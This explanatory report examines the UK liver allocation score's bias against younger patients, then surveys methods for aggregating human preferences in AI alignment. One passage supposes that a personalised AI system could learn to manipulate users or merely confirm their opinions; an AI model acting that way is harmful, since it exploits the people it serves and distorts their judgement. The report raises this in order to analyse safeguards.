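The UK's system for allocating donated livers is closer to a test of maximising what is good for people, because its statistical formula counts how long they live instead of what they approve of. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, introduced this system, the National Liver Offering Scheme, in March 2018. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient mainly by need.

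Under the scheme, most adults on the national waiting list get a *Transplant Benefit Score* for each liver that becomes available from a brain-dead donor. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* notes that the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. Statistical models predict how long the patient would survive with the transplant and without it, and the score is the difference. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

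Choosing the patient with the most to gain each time is a way to maximise the total years of life gained. This should favour younger patients, who have more years ahead of them, but the models count only the first five years. The table shows the effect on two imaginary patients whose survival is known exactly.

| | Aged 30 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
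| Survival with a transplant | 30 years | 12 years |
| Lifetime gain | 27 years | 11 years |
| Gain within five years | 2 years | 4 years |

The younger patient gains far more over a lifetime but has half the score. The score doesn't count the decades a patient might live after the five-year window. Within the window, a patient can gain at most five years minus the time they would survive without a transplant. Younger patients tend to survive longer without one, so they have less room to gain.

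The main study of this effect is a 2024 paper by Antony Attia and colleagues. Seven patient organisations quote it in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement asking for changes to the scheme. Attia and colleagues report that the allocation of livers shifted from younger to older patients after the scheme began. To see why, they calculated scores using records from 1,808 people with chronic liver disease at Scotland's transplant unit, combined with representative synthetic data. On three standard measures, the median patient aged 25 to 49 was as ill, or very nearly as ill, as the median patient aged 60 or over, but their scores were very different.

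| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Even a younger patient with the median prediction of 861 days who was certain to survive all five years (1,826 days) after a transplant would have scored only 965. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer while still too well to meet the usual minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients had to be extremely ill to reach the same score. Attia and colleagues found no such priority by age in the American system or in Eurotransplant, which covers several European countries.

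*Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, quotes a patient group that warned in 2015, three years before the scheme launched, that a five-year cap would underestimate what younger people stood to gain. The scheme's developers had chosen five years because they had no data beyond that.

Narayanan and colleagues also retell the story of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis whom the *Financial Times* interviewed in 2023. She found out by accident that a score would determine her place in the queue. Her liver doctors knew little about how the score worked and couldn't override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, it repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand.

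One liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score highly enough to get priority, however ill they were. Younger patients could still get a liver from a donor whose heart had stopped, because those livers are outside the scoring system and transplant centres choose who receives them. These livers accounted for about a quarter of the transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years.

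### Did the scheme save lives?

The scheme did well at first by the standards its developers had set. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how they chose the score. They simulated allocating livers by survival without a transplant, by survival with one, and by the difference between the two. The difference gave the best results, measured by deaths on the waiting list and years of life. In the first two years of the real scheme, deaths on the waiting list fell, patients survived longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant didn't get worse.

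The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* follows patients for a year after they join the waiting list. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% died or became too ill for a transplant in that time. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year.

These are before-and-after comparisons, and the score wasn't the only thing that changed. The scheme also replaced regional allocation with a national list, which by itself would help very ill patients in areas that had been short of livers. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this explains at least part of the improvement. The pandemic also disrupted the scheme and led to the score being suspended for several months in 2020.

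After critics attacked the score's treatment of cancer patients, Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended it in a letter to *The Lancet*, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' article, Prasad and colleagues argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly if they have a transplant early, because the cancer comes back. They also pointed to the fall in waiting-list deaths. The cancer argument is a reason for some young patients to wait, but it doesn't apply to those without cancer. The same reader adds that the old ranking by need was also a statistical formula, so going back to it wouldn't take statistics out of the decision.

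I think the critics' own evidence supports a better defence of the scheme. Attia and colleagues report that it evened out death rates across age groups, which suggests that older patients had previously been at a disadvantage. Someone who cares most about preventing deaths on the waiting list could reasonably welcome the shift towards older patients.

The five-year window pushes the score towards preventing early deaths, which is a different aim from maximising years of life. In the table of two imaginary patients, the 65-year-old would die first without a transplant, but the 30-year-old would gain more years from one. Narayanan and colleagues note that about 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant. Predicted survival with a transplant is therefore about four and a half years for most groups, and has little effect on the ranking. As a result, the score mostly measures how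 soon someone will die without a transplant, although it was supposed to measure benefit.

### The objective or the model?

Either the five-year window or errors in the predictions could account for the gap between younger and older patients.

Suppose first that the predictions are correct. The median scores differ by 611 days, about 20 months. A longer window would close the gap if the younger patients gained that much more than the older ones after the fifth year. That seems likely when the younger patients are at least a decade younger, so the choice of objective could be the whole problem.

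Now suppose the window stays the same but the model is wrong about younger patients, who would survive only 263 days without a transplant, as older patients do. Subtracting this from their predicted survival of 1,573 days with a transplant gives 1,310, almost the same as the older patients' median score, so the model's error would account for nearly all of the gap between the two groups' scores.

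Older people may well die sooner than younger people with equally damaged livers, but a threefold difference in survival is surprising when the standard measures of severity are so similar. Predictions of survival without a transplant are also hard to check, because many of the sickest patients get a transplant and nobody finds out how long they would have lived without one. Attia and colleagues warn that the short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may both make the predictions less accurate.

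Other problems with the score are easier to attribute to the model. Narayanan and colleagues describe how it predicted that patients with cancer would live *longer* without a transplant than otherwise identical patients without cancer. The developers had fitted separate models for the two groups, using different sources of data, which may explain the error. In the score's first three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through it. NHS Blood and Transplant revised the score in October 2022.

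The predictions also depended on technical choices that few patients could have known about. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a paper on updating the score, reports that statisticians got unexpected results when they tried to re-estimate the models. They examined the effect of using patients who joined the list in a different year as the baseline, and the scheme's advisory group agreed in 2021 to change the baseline.

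I would blame the age gap more on the objective than on the quality of the predictions. Better predictions might narrow the gap, but a five-year prediction leaves out the decades that a young person might live afterwards. Narayanan and colleagues make a similar point about algorithms in general. Public discussion of the score focused on its inputs, but what it was predicting mattered more.

The liver scheme is therefore an awkward example for critics of adding up, because its age gap comes from a poor measure of the total. A true lifetime total would have favoured the young. But correcting the measure would bring back the moral disagreement. A 65-year-old with a year to live would then lose out to a 30-year-old who could wait three years for a transplant. The older patient could object, as critics of averaging do, that somebody else's extra decades don't benefit them.

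Measuring only survival also leaves out what life is like on the waiting list. PSC Support and the other patient organisations cite a patient who waited more than three years for a liver and by the second year was too ill to work or do much except nap on the sofa. The score gives patients lower priority the longer they can expect to survive in that condition. Weighting each year by its quality, as NICE does with QALYs, would reduce this problem, but the patient groups accept that quality of life is hard to measure fairly across different liver diseases.

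### The review of the scheme

NHS Blood and Transplant has since reviewed the scheme. *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support's response to a draft of the review in September 2025, describes the main recommendations. They include a need-based score that accounts for quality of life and other medical factors, an end to using age as an unadjusted variable, a way for patients to appeal, and a tool for calculating scores. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors typically diagnose in people's twenties or thirties. It welcomed the recommendations but complained that some changes agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

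Basing the score on need would largely mean no longer trying to maximise years of life. Narayanan and colleagues think the current score already mostly prioritises patients by need, so the change would make this official, though with a different measure of need. Whether younger patients would do better depends on that measure. If it used the same predictions of survival without a transplant, removing the five-year window would make little difference to them.

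In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that its statisticians were still working out what effect the recommendations would have. Around the end of the year, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Mumford is NHS Blood and Transplant's head of organ donation and transplantation studies, and Rowe co-authored Attia's study of age.

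## What can AI designers use in place of one averaged score?

AI designers can combine people's comparisons by a different rule, check results for each group, record disagreement, ask more informative questions, or give different users different answers. They can also start from written principles instead of a score. Most of these methods fix a particular fault of pooled feedback, but somebody still has to decide whose preferences count and what to do when they conflict.

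### Nash learning

RLHF gives every answer a score and trains a model towards the highest ones. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces this score with a preference model, which predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person would prefer one answer to another. Developers then compare *policies* (rules for how often to give each answer). One policy beats another if people prefer its answers more than half the time, and developers look for a policy that no other policy beats. In game theory, two players who both use such a policy are in a *Nash equilibrium*, because neither can do better by switching.

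Suppose people's rankings of three answers form a Condorcet cycle.

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

A beats B by 65% to 35%, B beats C by 75% to 25%, and C beats A by 60% to 40%. RLHF would rank B first because B has the highest Borda count, but a model that always gave A would beat one that always gave B.

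The Nash policy gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Against a model that always gives A, it ties when it also gives A, loses by 30 points when it gives B, and wins by 20 points when it gives C, so its average margin is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.3 × 20 = 0. Its average margins against models that always give B (0.5 × 30 − 0.3 × 50) or C (0.2 × 50 − 0.5 × 20) are also zero, so no answer or mixture of answers beats it on average.

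Social choice theorists call this mixture a *maximal lottery*. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that Nash learning and several variants approximate it. If one answer wins a majority against every other, the lottery always picks that answer, so the five voters in the Borda example would get A. The paper also cites a proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that only maximal lotteries satisfy versions of Arrow's main conditions adapted to lotteries. Exact copies of an answer don't affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that near-copies still can.

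A language model can produce far too many answers to list, so in practice developers train it by self-play. They compare its answers with answers from versions of itself and shift it towards those that the preference model predicts people will prefer.

Nash learning also has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average utility. The argument is short enough to give for the case where utilities run from 0 to 1 and people choose with a logistic slope of 5. Let *u* be a person's utility for the Nash policy's answer and *v* their utility for the answer with the highest average. The margin is the chance that they prefer the first answer minus the chance that they prefer the second. If the first is better for them by *d*, the margin is at most 2.5*d*. If it is worse by *d*, the margin is at most −0.987*d*. In both cases,

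*margin ≤ 2.5u − 0.987v*.

The same inequality holds for the averages over everybody. Since nothing beats the Nash policy, its average margin is at least zero, so its average utility is at least 0.987/2.5, or 39.5%, of the best achievable. The distortion is therefore at most 2.53, and no method can guarantee a lower figure when each person makes one comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove the result for every slope, with or without a limit on drift.

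This guarantee covers only the average, and a maximal lottery can ignore a minority completely. If students always choose the content they prefer and there is no limit on drift, Nash learning produces answers that never include the Pell Grant, because 80% of users prefer something else. Randomising also suits some requests better than others, since a user may be glad of a different story each time but won't want a different answer each time about the dose of a medicine.

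### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues made an early attempt to protect minorities directly in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). They first tested how well a single reward model predicts the choices of two groups with different tastes, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
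| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so at two to one the model was already useless for the minority.

One alternative starts with several reward models. It assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to its annotators, and repeats. In one experiment, this sorted every annotator into the right group after four rounds. Designers then train the language model on the reward of whichever group is currently doing worst.

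On one pair of groups, the max-min model beat the original language model in 57.8% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 55.6% by the second's. A model trained on a single reward, fitted to annotators with a ten-to-one majority, won 56.0% and 45.0%. But the max-min model was trained on evenly split annotators, and a single reward fitted to an even split came much closer to it, with 55.9% and 52.6%. The test had only 50 prompts, so the gaps between these two models amount to one or two prompts each. On another pair of groups, the max-min method had a clearer advantage of eight points for one group.

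The models in these experiments are small and old by 2026 standards, and the method is awkward to run. *MPO* (2025) notes that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and fitting several reward models takes a lot of resources.

Identifying the worst-off group is also a problem. Maximin requires levels of wellbeing that can be compared across groups, but comparisons between answers reveal only differences, so someone has to set a common zero for the groups before training starts. If a tiny group is worst off, its tastes determine the model's behaviour for everybody until another group falls below it.

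### Guarantees for several groups

A chatbot that knows which groups a user belongs to can tailor its answers to those groups instead of giving everyone the same answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this to extend the Nash learning guarantee to every group on a list.

If the groups don't overlap, developers can simply run Nash learning separately for each one. But someone who works from home, has children and knows a lot about coffee belongs to three groups and can only get one answer. Training separately for every combination would quickly use up the data, since ten yes-or-no characteristics have 1,024 combinations. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep a policy for each group and blend the policies of all the groups a user belongs to. After each comparison, they update the policies for that user's groups.

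With enough data, the best fixed policy for any group would multiply that group's average utility by at most the Nash learning ratio. The ratio approaches 1 if the group's members all have the same favourite answer and the limit on drift allows the model to give it.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison from each training participant's ratings, then used other participants' ratings to measure how well each method served six overlapping groups. One group was everyone, and the others were defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In a second test, a language model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing each of 16 kinds of person. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-served group. A distortion of 1 means the method did as well as the best fixed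 policy for that group.

| | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice, with no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the worst-served group of coffee drinkers, Nash learning was worse than serving coffees at random. Nash learning raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. Random choice did badly in the second test partly because two of the six answers about the sky were wrong.

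In these main tests, the simulated participants always chose the option they had rated higher. The theory doesn't guarantee good results in that case, so getting them is encouraging, but the tests used menus of only four and six options.

The guarantee applies only to groups listed in advance, so it doesn't protect a group that nobody thought of or a minority within a listed group. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgement, after looking at a reserved sample of the data. Reaching the same accuracy also takes about ten times as many comparisons in total for a group that makes up 1% of users as for one that makes up 10%. And the chatbot has to know which groups a user belongs to when it answers. Students might not want to disclose their family's income to get better advice, and the same information could help a badly trained model find vulnerable users.

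### Keeping disagreement in the reward model

If developers don't know the groups, they can still record how much people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of just one. Suppose a harmful answer would score 10 by one standard and −8 by another, while a polite refusal would score 0 by both. The harmful answer has the higher average, 1 compared with 0. A cautious designer who compares the lowest plausible scores would choose the refusal.

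Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on the Anthropic data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method detected the conflict without information on which standard each annotator had used. The cautious rule greatly reduced how often the reward model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt above a harmless one.

Judging options by their low scores works better for safety than for meeting the needs of minorities. In the Pell Grant example, grant information has no value for 80% of students, so a rule based on low scores would reject it too. The estimated range shows that people disagree, but not who they are or which of them has more at stake.

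*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several reward models, together called an *ensemble*. An ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the share of models that score the first answer higher matches the share of people who prefer it. If people split 60–40, three out of five models should score the majority's choice higher. A single model that always favors the majority's choice would represent its support as 100% instead of 60%, an error of 40 percentage points.

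Few models are needed. A number proportional to 1/*ε* is enough to bring the average squared error down to *ε*, however many people there are. In practice, Halpern and colleagues fit the first model to the observed vote shares, fit each later model to the remaining error, and adjust the weights. On four datasets, two to four models were enough to beat any single model that makes an all-or-nothing choice on each pair, and the gains tapered off at about six. This comparison is lenient, because a Bradley–Terry model predicts percentages and can also express a 60–40 split.

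A calibrated ensemble may not contain the viewpoints of real people. Suppose half the population likes formal, long answers and the other half likes informal, short ones. If each comparison in the data varies only formality or only length, every comparison splits 50–50. An ensemble with one model for formal, short answers and another for informal, long ones would match those splits without representing anybody. Halpern and colleagues accept that pooled comparisons can't identify the true mix of preferences.

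They also prove that developers can remove the most extreme models without losing much calibration. That might remove a model that endorses abuse, but they define an outlier by how often it disagrees with the population, so it could also remove a model that reflects a small minority's unusual but reasonable views.

Finally, a designer has to decide how to turn the ensemble into answers. A system could show several answers, give one that fits the user's stated preference, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight. Random selection keeps story ideas varied, but it would be a bad way to answer a factual question that 10% of people get wrong. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested questions.

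### Asking each person two questions

The methods so far make better use of the usual comparisons, but some of the missing information is easy to collect. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2. Someone who cares about equality would choose the first, which also has the higher Nash welfare (2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1).

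If each person compares the two answers once, the votes split 50–50, just as they would if both answers were worth 2 to everybody.

Suppose each person also judges a second pair of answers that differ in the same way as the first. Someone who is indifferent has a 50% chance of choosing the same kind of answer both times. With a logistic slope of 1, someone whose utilities for the two kinds differ by 1 picks the kind they prefer 73% of the time, so their two choices match with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%.

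| Population | Split on each pair | People who choose the same way twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50–50 | 50% |
| Half gain 1 and half lose 1 | 50–50 | 61% |

Pooled data show only the second column, so extra comparisons from each person help only if the training method takes into account which choices came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that the lower limits on distortion for RLHF and Nash learning stay the same however many comparisons each person makes.

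The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes similar gains from asking people to pick the best of three answers and from recording how long they take to choose. All these methods infer strength of feeling from behaviour, so a careful annotator may seem to care more than a tired one, even if both care equally. Comparing different people's scales is therefore still a problem, and annotators whose answers change for no clear reason make it worse.

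### Personalisation

If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a chatbot can give each person what they like. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. Developers can give a model notes about the user before it answers, or train a small set of extra parameters for each user. Gârbacea reports that personalised models do 15% to 30% better than non-personalised ones on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text.

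Personalisation seems clearly right for tone, length and level of detail. Nobody loses when a beginner gets a simpler explanation than an expert does, so no collective decision is needed. Personalisation is riskier when a user's preferences work against their interests. A system that learns what each person responds to can also learn how to manipulate them, and one that always confirms their opinions makes it harder for them to change their minds. Gârbacea proposes letting users inspect and correct what the system has learned about them, and making sure they still meet other points of view.

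Personalisation can't settle a decision that people share. If two patients need the same donor liver, only one can have it, even if each has an assistant that argues perfectly for their interests. A town's flood defences and an online forum's rules are also shared, so they can't be tailored to each person.

It also leaves out people who are affected by an answer but aren't using the system. If a landlord asks for help with a threatening letter to a tenant, a model trained only on the landlord's preferences isn't trained to consider the tenant. Gârbacea therefore argues that factual accuracy, safety and protection from harm to others should be the same for all users, whatever they prefer. She proposes that people set these limits through open deliberation and be able to challenge them. This is a sensible division, but it leaves hard disagreements about where to set the limits, which still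 need a collective answer.

### Limiting harm in shared decisions

When people must share a decision, designers can maximise total utility while limiting how much any one person loses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for models that make many decisions.

Suppose a system repeatedly makes the same kind of decision for the five people in the running example, following either policy A or policy B each time. Always using B gives the highest average but leaves the fifth person at 1. If nobody may lose more than one point on average compared with A, the system can use B 20% of the time. The fifth person then averages 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1, or 5, the other four average 6.4, and the overall mean is 6.12. The stricter the limit, the more often the system must use A. Wojtowicz and colleagues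 show that protecting the worst-off person as much as possible is a special case of this approach.

The designer has to choose the limit and the starting point for measuring losses. Wojtowicz and colleagues start from a random choice between the options. The method also needs an estimate of each person's utilities on a shared scale, and assumes that those utilities are weighted sums of known features. It works best for repeated decisions, because a single transplant can't be divided between patients.

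Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe how to put off choosing a formula by building a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for each of a wide range of formulas, from the average to the worst case. Officials would still have to choose a policy, but they could compare a few concrete ones instead of arguing about whether inequality aversion should be 0.5 or 0.55.

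### Principles instead of scores

A developer can also start with rules for how a model should behave. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model checks answers against a written list of principles, so people need to compare fewer answers. The list could come from the developer or from the public.

In Collective Constitutional AI, a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans voted on possible principles for a chatbot and proposed their own. The researchers then trained a model on a list built from statements with broad support. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to judge possible answers and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposed changes and rejected others.

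Public input gives people a say over the rules without assuming that every choice they make in a chat is good for them. But voting on principles is also a form of aggregation, so it has the same problems as other votes on connected questions. Suppose the public considers three rules: tell adults about drug doses when they ask, never tell children about them, and never try to find out a user's age. A third of voters reject only the first rule, another third reject only the second, and the rest reject only the third. Each rule then has a two-thirds majority, but no chatbot can follow all three. Somebody also has to decide whom to invite, which suggestions to merge and how much support is enough.

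Principles can conflict even when everyone accepts them. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each principle as a voter. If developers pool the principles' judgements to fit a reward model, an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another can still get the higher reward. The same failure occurred with answers C and C′ earlier in the report, where the judgements came from people.

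Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can still occur with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width with bounded parameters. For linear rewards, the problem disappears under idealised conditions in which the training comparisons cover every kind of difference evenly. Choosing training data more carefully might therefore help, although majorities of principles can still lose out even under those idealised conditions.

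Some philosophers would replace the aim of satisfying preferences. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argued in 2025 that AI systems should follow principles that come from a fair process and can be justified to the people they affect. On this view, the landlord's great satisfaction with the letter isn't enough to justify it to the tenant. Unlike an average, this approach takes the separateness of persons seriously. But a fair process has to end in a decision, and people who reject averaging disagree about how to weigh many weak claims against one strong claim. A process that compares complaints one at a time faces the objections to Scanlon's test, while one that lets them add up needs something like the rules for limited aggregation.

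Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, also in 2025, proposed judging an AI system by standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people with a stake in that role. We already judge human professionals this way. A good tutor doesn't write a pupil's essay just because the pupil would prefer it, and a good doctor doesn't prescribe whatever gets the best ratings. Role-based standards therefore deal well with flattery. They help less when the negotiators can't agree, because the negotiators then need a vote, a compromise or someone with the authority to decide, and those with the most bargaining power may get the most favourable standards.

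### What laboratories use

Published accounts show that leading laboratories combine several of these approaches. In their June 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues describe pooled comparisons as standard and say that split votes are often reduced to the majority's choice. OpenAI has described training on a mixture of reward signals, alongside its Model Spec. Anthropic trains Claude with a written constitution and published a new version in January 2026. Users can also personalise ChatGPT by giving it standing instructions, and it can remember earlier conversations.

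The research described here on maximal lotteries, max-min training, groupwise guarantees and calibrated ensembles is theoretical and experimental, and includes no documented use in a major commercial chatbot. AI labs publish few details about how they combine people's judgements, so outsiders often can't tell which rule a system uses or whom it favours.
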